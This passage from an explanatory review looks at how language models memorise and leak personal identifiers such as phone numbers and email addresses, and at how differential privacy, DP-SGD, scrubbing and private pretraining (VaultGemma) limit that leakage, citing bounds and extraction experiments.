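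They then used a stricter measure related to counterfactual memorisation, which counts a string as memorised only when its loss falls below the lowest loss reached by a model trained without it. This measure reversed the order. Frequent strings shared more of their structure with other strings, so a model could learn much about them without training on them. A sharp drop in loss is therefore better evidence of memorisation for a randomly assigned phone number than for a name-based email address.

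### Collocation measures remain untested

No published study appears to have tested whether PMI, G² or another standard collocation measure, calculated from the training text, predicts memorisation of personal strings or of text in general. The closest studies use counts of n-grams (strings of n consecutive tokens or words) or calculate something like PMI from the model's own probabilities.

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compares models' output on translation, trivia, exam questions and mathematics problems with n-gram statistics from their pretraining data. It finds that factual question answering depends more on memorisation than the other tasks do. A trivia answer usually appears in many documents, and the model can word it in several ways, so this result is weak evidence of whether a model will reproduce one person's phone number exactly. The experiments on email addresses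 are more relevant, but they count shared strings without comparing the counts with chance, so they measure something closer to raw frequency than to PMI.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested a score related to PMI but computed from the model's probabilities. They had GPT-Neo generate 20 continuations for each of 1,000 prefixes from the Pile, then tried to pick out the true one. The score compares a continuation's log-probability after its prefix with its log-probability without the prefix. It did only marginally better than choosing the most probable continuation, so correcting for how likely a string is in general added little. However, the test ranks continuations of the same prefix and doesn't predict which strings a model will memorise.

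Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical argument for a simpler predictor, the number of different continuations a prefix has in the training data. They argue that a model is less likely to memorise what follows the prefix when there are many. Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so it can reproduce at most one of those continuations. If "Whitlock, Tel." precedes a current number 60 times and an old number 40 times, greedy decoding from that prompt can reproduce the number in at most 60 of those 100 passages.

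The relevant figure is the share of a prefix's occurrences that the target follows. PMI can hide differences in this share, as it did for the two surnames after "Dana". But the share isn't enough either, because a long prefix that occurs once has a share of 100% whether or not the model has learned the continuation. A fair test of PMI would have to compare it with this share and with the number of copies, and vary them independently. Huang and colleagues point out that most of what researchers know about the causes of verbatim memorisation comes from observing existing text.

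## What differential privacy guarantees for rare and repeated strings

The predictors so far rank strings by risk, but a developer who relies on the ranking will miss some risky strings. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single record can change the model, whatever the record contains. This mathematical guarantee holds for every prompt and method of attack. However, it covers records rather than strings, so it weakens quickly when the same phone number occurs in several records.

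### The definition and the training method

Let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A training procedure M, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

O could be the set of all models that complete "Dana Whitlock, Tel." with 555-0142. A model trained without Whitlock's record has some probability of doing this by chance. Training on the record can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, which is about 7.4 when ε is 2, and then add at most δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Researchers call the guarantee pure differential privacy when δ is zero.

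The usual method for language models is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each batch of text, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to reduce its loss. DP-SGD treats each record separately:

1. The program draws a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It computes one gradient per record.
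3. It clips the gradients, shortening any that exceed a fixed length C to exactly C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.
5. It divides the total by the batch size and updates the model.
6. An accounting method converts the noise level, the sampling rate and the number of updates into values of ε and δ for the whole run.

Clipping limits how far any one record can shift the total gradient, even a record with an unusual name and number, and the noise masks a shift of that size. The model still learns grammar because thousands of records shift it in the same direction. It can learn a phone number that occurs in thousands of records for the same reason.

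### The phone-number bound

The developer chooses what counts as a record. It can be a training example, a sequence of fixed length, or everything one person wrote. If an email thread is one record and Whitlock's signature occurs five times in it, the guarantee covers all five copies together. If the copies are in five separate records, removing them takes five steps, and each step can change the probability by a factor of up to e^ε. For k records the factor is up to e^(kε), a rule known as group privacy. The δ term also grows, to as much as k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ.

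Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, apply this to extraction. They prove that an attacker's chance of obtaining a secret from one record is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without that record, plus δ. Someone who knows nothing about a seven-digit number has a one in ten million chance of guessing it. Under pure differential privacy with ε = 2, the bound is:

| Separate records containing the number | Factor | Highest possible chance of extraction |
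|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0000007 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.12 |
| 8 | 8.9 million | 0.89 |
| 9 | 66 million | No useful limit |

Seven random digits contain about 23 bits, and each extra record reveals 2.9 bits, so eight records reveal nearly all of them. A more exact calculation using Che and colleagues' method gives 0.88 for eight records and 0.98 for nine.

These figures are upper limits on risk. A model trained on eight copies may have almost no chance of printing the number, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a chance of 89%. Che and colleagues construct artificial procedures that reach the limit for a single record, so no general theorem could set a lower one. The risk from real training on text may be far below the limit.

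The bound also depends on what the attacker already knows. If the attacker knows that the number begins with 555, only 10,000 endings remain, and the bound rises to 0.0007 if the number appears in one record and 0.3 if it appears in four. If it appears in five, the bound gives no limit. Without the model, an attacker might guess an email address correctly half the time if it follows an obvious pattern, and then differential privacy guarantees very little.

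The bound therefore depends on how many separate records contain the string and how easy the string is to guess. PMI and the other association measures matter only because a strong association between the parts of a string can make it easier to guess.

### Repeated identifiers in private fine-tuning

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured what private training achieves in practice. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, including Google's VaultGemma, which was pretrained with differential privacy. The fine-tuning data contained 75,000 examples from three tasks, plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each planted 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They ran every combination three times. They gave each model the text before an identifier and counted a success if the identifier appeared anywhere in the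 greedy output.

| Model and training | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary | 0% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, clipping only | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 38.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | 0.8% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B, clipping only | 0% | 5.1% | 40.8% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
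| Gemma 3 1B, clipping only | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 83.3% |
| VaultGemma 1B, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| VaultGemma 1B, clipping only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 45.0% |
| All four, DP-SGD with ε = 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under ordinary training, two models revealed more than half of the identifiers by 10 copies, and Gemma 3 did so by 50. Each column contains different identifiers, so Noor and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 identifiers at several copy counts. The share extracted rose from zero at one copy to 36% at five and 90% at ten.

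These thresholds depend on the training settings as much as on the model. In a separate set of runs, Noor and colleagues chose the settings that gave each model the best task performance. VaultGemma then revealed 95.8% of the identifiers with 10 copies, compared with none in the table. Gemma 3 revealed 29.8% of those with a single copy, though this result varied widely between runs. Private pretraining didn't protect the data used later in VaultGemma's ordinary fine-tuning.

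Clipping alone delayed extraction in Llama and Gemma 2, but both still revealed every identifier that had 50 copies. In Gemma 3, clipping alone made extraction at 50 copies more common.

With the noise added, none of the 9,600 tests succeeded. Ten random samples per identifier also recovered nothing, as did greedy tests at ε = 3 and ε = 8 with 1, 10 and 50 copies. The guarantee doesn't explain these results, because with the δ of 0.00001 that Noor and colleagues used, the group bound at ε = 5 gives no useful limit from four copies onwards, however long the number is. Protection in practice was far better than the guarantee, but only against the attacks they tried, and the 50-copy group contained only 80 identifiers.

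The private models also learned less of everything else. The table compares ordinary and private training on two of the tasks. In the first, the model decides how two sentences relate, and guessing among the three answers gets about 33%. In the second, the model lists the personal data in a passage, and the score gives partial credit.

| Model | Sentence pairs, ordinary | Sentence pairs, private | Personal data, ordinary | Personal data, private |
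|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 47.4% | 98.9% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 73.8% | 99.3% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74.6% | 58.0% | 96.7% | 74.5% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 54.1% | 32.4% | 96.5% | 63.4% |

The absence of leaks could simply reflect weak training, since a model that has learned little can reveal little. This explanation is less likely for Gemma 2. With the best settings and ε = 5, the private model scored 96.2% on personal data and 79.2% on sentence pairs, yet it revealed none of the identifiers that had 1, 10 or 50 copies in the training data. Weak training is harder to rule out for Llama, because better settings hardly improved its score on sentence pairs.

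### Audit scores and copy counts

Developers often audit a model with statistical scores because these take less compute than extraction attacks. Noor and colleagues tested whether such scores identify which planted strings leak, pooling results from ordinary and clipping-only training. The model's loss on a string and the string's exposure each had an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance, and a recent test for detecting training data had an AUC of 0.54. The same test distinguished training examples from unseen ones with an AUC above 0.96 in several of the ordinarily trained models. A score can therefore detect that a model has trained on someone's record but predict little better than chance whether the model will leak the phone number in it.

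Ranking the strings only by their number of copies would have predicted extraction much better than any of the audit scores did. This ranking's AUC, calculated from the published extraction rates, is between 0.94 and 0.97 for each model under ordinary training. The experiment favours this predictor, since the counts range from 1 to 50 and everything else is similar, but counting copies requires no access to the model.

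### Leaks after private training, and scrubbing

Earlier experiments did find leaks from privately trained models. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on court cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers, with and without DP-SGD at ε = 8. They generated about 4 million tokens from each model without a prompt and excluded personal strings that GPT-2 also produced before fine-tuning. On the court cases, the largest model they tested this way revealed 23% of the personal strings after ordinary training and 3% after private training.

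Strings leaked roughly in proportion to their number of copies, and private training lowered the rate about tenfold at every count. Strings that occurred once sometimes leaked from the ordinary models but never from the private ones. On the Enron emails, the private model printed no real phone numbers, but it did print email addresses that were just as long in tokens. This difference is expected under the bound, since the addresses usually resemble the owner's name, as Lukas and colleagues point out.

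Private training also made it harder for an attacker to identify a name redacted from a court case, given a list of 100 possible names. The attacker chose the right name 70% of the time with the ordinary model and 8% with the private one, compared with 1% by chance.

The alternative they tested was scrubbing, in which software finds personal strings and masks them before training. The results for the court cases, with GPT-2 Large, were:

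| Training | Perplexity on new text | Personal strings revealed | Right name chosen from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 | 23% | 70% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 14 | 3% | 8% |
| Scrubbing | 16 | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 16 | 0% | 1% |

The zeros overstate how well scrubbing works. Lukas and colleagues used the same software to scrub the text and to look for leaks, so a name that the software doesn't recognise would be neither removed nor counted as a leak. They cite tests on clinical records in which such tools found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers. Scrubbing also failed to hide which court cases the model had trained on, whereas DP-SGD reduced detection to chance. Their experiments predate current models, but the software's failures to recognise personal data would affect a newer model in the same way.

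A milder form of scrubbing replaces only the repeats. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, kept the first occurrence of each email address in 10,000 Enron messages and replaced all later ones with invented addresses of the same format. The most common address had occurred 879 times. Averaged over training, the share of addresses that the model printed fell from 0.31% to 0.05%, while perplexity rose by 5.7%. The method carries no guarantee by itself, but combined with DP-SGD it would reduce k to 1, where the guarantee is strongest, for every address that the software finds.

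### VaultGemma

Fine-tuning with DP-SGD does not protect identifiers that the model memorised in pretraining. Protecting those requires private pretraining, which takes a lot of compute. Google privately pretrained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, on 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 updates with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. Batches that large reduce the effect of the noise that DP-SGD adds to the gradients.

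VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. In *VaultGemma* (2025), which announced the model, Sinha and McKenna explain that it essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

Even one web page can produce several copies. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, although fewer than three times for most sources, and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate sequence. With seven copies, the ceiling for a seven-digit number is already 0.12. If the number appears on two such pages, 14 sequences may contain it and the guarantee gives no useful limit. (The δ term is too small to matter here, adding only about 0.001 at eight copies.)

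Google prompted VaultGemma with about a million 50-token prefixes sampled at random from its training data, and the model never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some of the continuations it was tested on. But a random sample contains few heavily repeated passages, so the test mostly confirmed what the privacy guarantee already implied for passages that are rarely repeated.

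In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) tested repeated passages, where the guarantee is weakest. They took 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile and excluded those with more than one continuation or obvious repetition. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

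The Pile is only a stand-in for VaultGemma's own training data, and a model can complete some passages without having memorised them. At least one completion is hard to explain without memorisation, because VaultGemma reproduced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, which has 40 effectively random characters. The result is compatible with the guarantee, which is weak for text with many copies.

Diwan and colleagues also sent 200 prompts such as "Email address of Alice is", and two returned details of real people. One was Mark Brown, an employee of Westminster City Council. His case is weak evidence of memorisation because the prompt supplied a common first name and the council's domain is widely known.

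Private pretraining cost a great deal of accuracy. The table gives the scores on three standard tests, with GPT-2 as an older comparison.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 6.0% | 39.8% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 51.1% | 71.3% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 47.9% | 61.0% |

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in longer answers. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% for factual accuracy and Gemma 3 1B averaged 50.4%. Gemma 3 is a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole difference.

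### One person's data in other people's records

Sinha and McKenna prefer a guarantee for each user when developers know which user each text came from. All of Whitlock's own emails would then count as one record. But colleagues also write down Whitlock's number, and those copies would be part of the colleagues' records. Lukas and colleagues describe this as the difference between protecting the people who provided the data and protecting the people it is about.

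*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts her friends Bob and Charlie about her divorce. Bob then discusses it with Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages leaves Bob's replies, which repeat the news. Deleting the whole conversation still leaves Bob's separate conversation with Charlie, which Alice was not part of. In another example, an Enron employee sent colleagues his wife's social security number to arrange insurance. She had no account at the company, so a privacy guarantee for each employee would treat the number as her husband's data.

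A developer could set the group size k high enough to cover everyone who might mention a person, but nobody knows that number in advance, and the extra noise would ruin the model. Brown, Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people wrote for public use. That would exclude the Enron emails, but not a home address that someone published to harass the resident, unless developers also checked the purpose of each public page.

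### Whether accurate models have to memorise rare strings

Privacy protection can make a model less accurate, as VaultGemma's low trivia score suggests. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that better methods could not remove all of this loss. For example, when a program learns to label photographs of birds, many species are rare, and some appear only once in the training data. If the program ignores the label on that one photograph, it will mislabel later photographs of the same species. Other single examples are outliers that will never recur, but the program can't distinguish them from the useful ones, so it has to memorise the labels of both to be as accurate as possible.

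Feldman expresses the cost as an inequality:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × expected number of single examples the model gets wrong

τ₁ is the average frequency of the kinds of example that occurred exactly once in the training data. If most of these kinds are extremely rare, τ₁ is close to zero and ignoring them adds almost nothing to the error rate. In text and images, a few kinds are common and a great many are rare, and τ₁ stays large enough that ignoring them raises the error rate noticeably. In Feldman's illustration, with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and a program that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

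Differential privacy limits this kind of memorisation through the same inequality as the phone-number bound. A private model's chance of giving the right label for a single example is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it, plus δ. This allows the model to learn a useful amount about a rare category but next to nothing about a rare phone number. With ten equally likely labels and ε = 1.8, the chance of giving the right label can rise from 10% to about 60%. For a seven-digit number, the same ε allows an increase only from one in ten million to about six in ten million.

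Feldman's argument covers labels, whereas a phone number is part of the example itself. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extend the argument to whole examples and give social security numbers as a motivating case. In their setup, each kind of example has some features that all its members share, and the rest are random. A program that has seen only one member can't tell which features are shared, so it has to keep nearly all of them to recognise the next member. They prove that in such tasks, including a simplified form of next-token prediction, every sufficiently accurate model must contain nearly all the information in many of its training examples. The proof doesn't show that an attacker could extract that information, although simple attacks succeeded on small models with artificial data.

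The argument requires useful and irrelevant details to be indistinguishable, which is rarely true of phone numbers and email addresses. Both have a recognisable format, so a developer can mask them and keep the rest of the page. Memorising a private number also helps a model only to predict further copies of that number. Training does reward this when signatures and quoted replies repeat the number, but hardly any user benefits. (A shop's phone number is different, because customers ask for it.)

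The available experiments also suggest that removing identifiers does little harm to model performance. Joshi and Smith's replacements raised perplexity by 5.7%, and Borkar and colleagues raised it by at most 1.6% when they deleted the riskiest tenth of passages before fine-tuning. It is also uncertain how well the theory describes real text. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and language support Feldman's account, but that it is unclear whether the results on necessity extend to more typical datasets.

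The argument is stronger for names, because a name that occurs on one page may belong to a private individual or to a minor novelist whom users will ask about, and its format doesn't show which. *SoK* (2023), another survey, says more generally that useful and useless rare examples look statistically alike during training. DP-SGD suppresses both, which would help explain why VaultGemma does so poorly on trivia. A developer who wants a model to learn about the novelist but not the private individual has to distinguish them by the content of the page, which can't be done with DP-SGD or a count of copies.
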